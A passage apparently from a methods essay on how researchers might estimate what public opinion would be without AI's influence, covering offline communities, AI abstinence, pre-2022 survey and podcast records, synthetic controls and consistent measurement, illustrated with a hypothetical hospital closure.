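Another remedy is to find people whom AI has hardly reached, such as a religious community that keeps off the internet. They would give a cleaner baseline than ordinary non-users because their friends avoid AI too. But such groups are small, and they usually live apart because they hold unusual values. If a monastery and a city disagreed about the hospital closure, AI's influence would be one of the less likely reasons, so the monastery's view would be a poor guide to what the city would have thought without AI.

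Ordinary people could instead give up AI for a period before joining a panel. Most of the effect of one persuasive conversation fades within months (Section 1), so a long break might remove most of it. A break might do less after years of daily use, or if changes in moral views last longer. Participants would also still live among people who use AI. Housing them together would reduce that contact, but jury sequestration shows that this is burdensome and does not undo the influence of what people heard beforehand.

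### Surveys and texts from before chatbots

Records from before November 2022 are the only source that chatbots can't have influenced. Researchers already value them for this reason. *The Dark Tetrad Traits Differentially Predict Gossip Frequency and Motives*, a study of gossip among MTurk workers, notes that its data come from May and June 2021, before the widespread use of generative AI.

The records get less useful with time because opinions change for many reasons. Other events also affected word use in the podcast data. Words such as "vaccine" surged in 2020 and 2021 and then declined, and technical words such as "GPU" climbed from 2022 to 2024 as the AI industry grew. If support for the closure was 38% in 2022 and had been rising by 1 point a year, a researcher would expect 42% in 2026. If the real figure was 55%, AI might explain the other 13 points, but so might a series of news reports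 about ambulance delays.

The uncertainty about how support would have changed without AI grows every year. Suppose events other than AI shift support unpredictably and independently each year, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. After 4 years the uncertainty is 4 points (2 × √4), and a 13-point rise stands out clearly. After 16 years it is 8 points, and the same rise would no longer be surprising.

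The synthetic controls from the podcast study could help here too. A researcher could find survey questions whose answers used to rise and fall with support for the closure, and use them to estimate what support would be now without chatbots' influence. This would work only if chatbots haven't influenced the answers to those questions. Yakura and colleagues could pick neutral words by scoring them against the models' output. Similarly, the researcher could ask chatbots for their views and keep only the questions on which they lean neither way. But a chatbot that gives balanced answers still changes what its users know, which might change their survey answers.

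Comparing old records with new ones also requires measuring both the same way. Yakura and colleagues noticed that "um" became unnaturally common in YouTube's transcripts from about May 2020, probably because YouTube had switched to software that wrote down filler words. They therefore transcribed every recording again with one program. Survey organisations that moved from telephone to online interviews around the same time can't redo their earlier interviews online.

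Researchers also can't go back and ask people in 2021 a new question. An archive may contain their views on rural hospitals and ambulance times, but probably not on whether an AI should be able to close a hospital without officials' approval, because few people then had any reason to ask about that.
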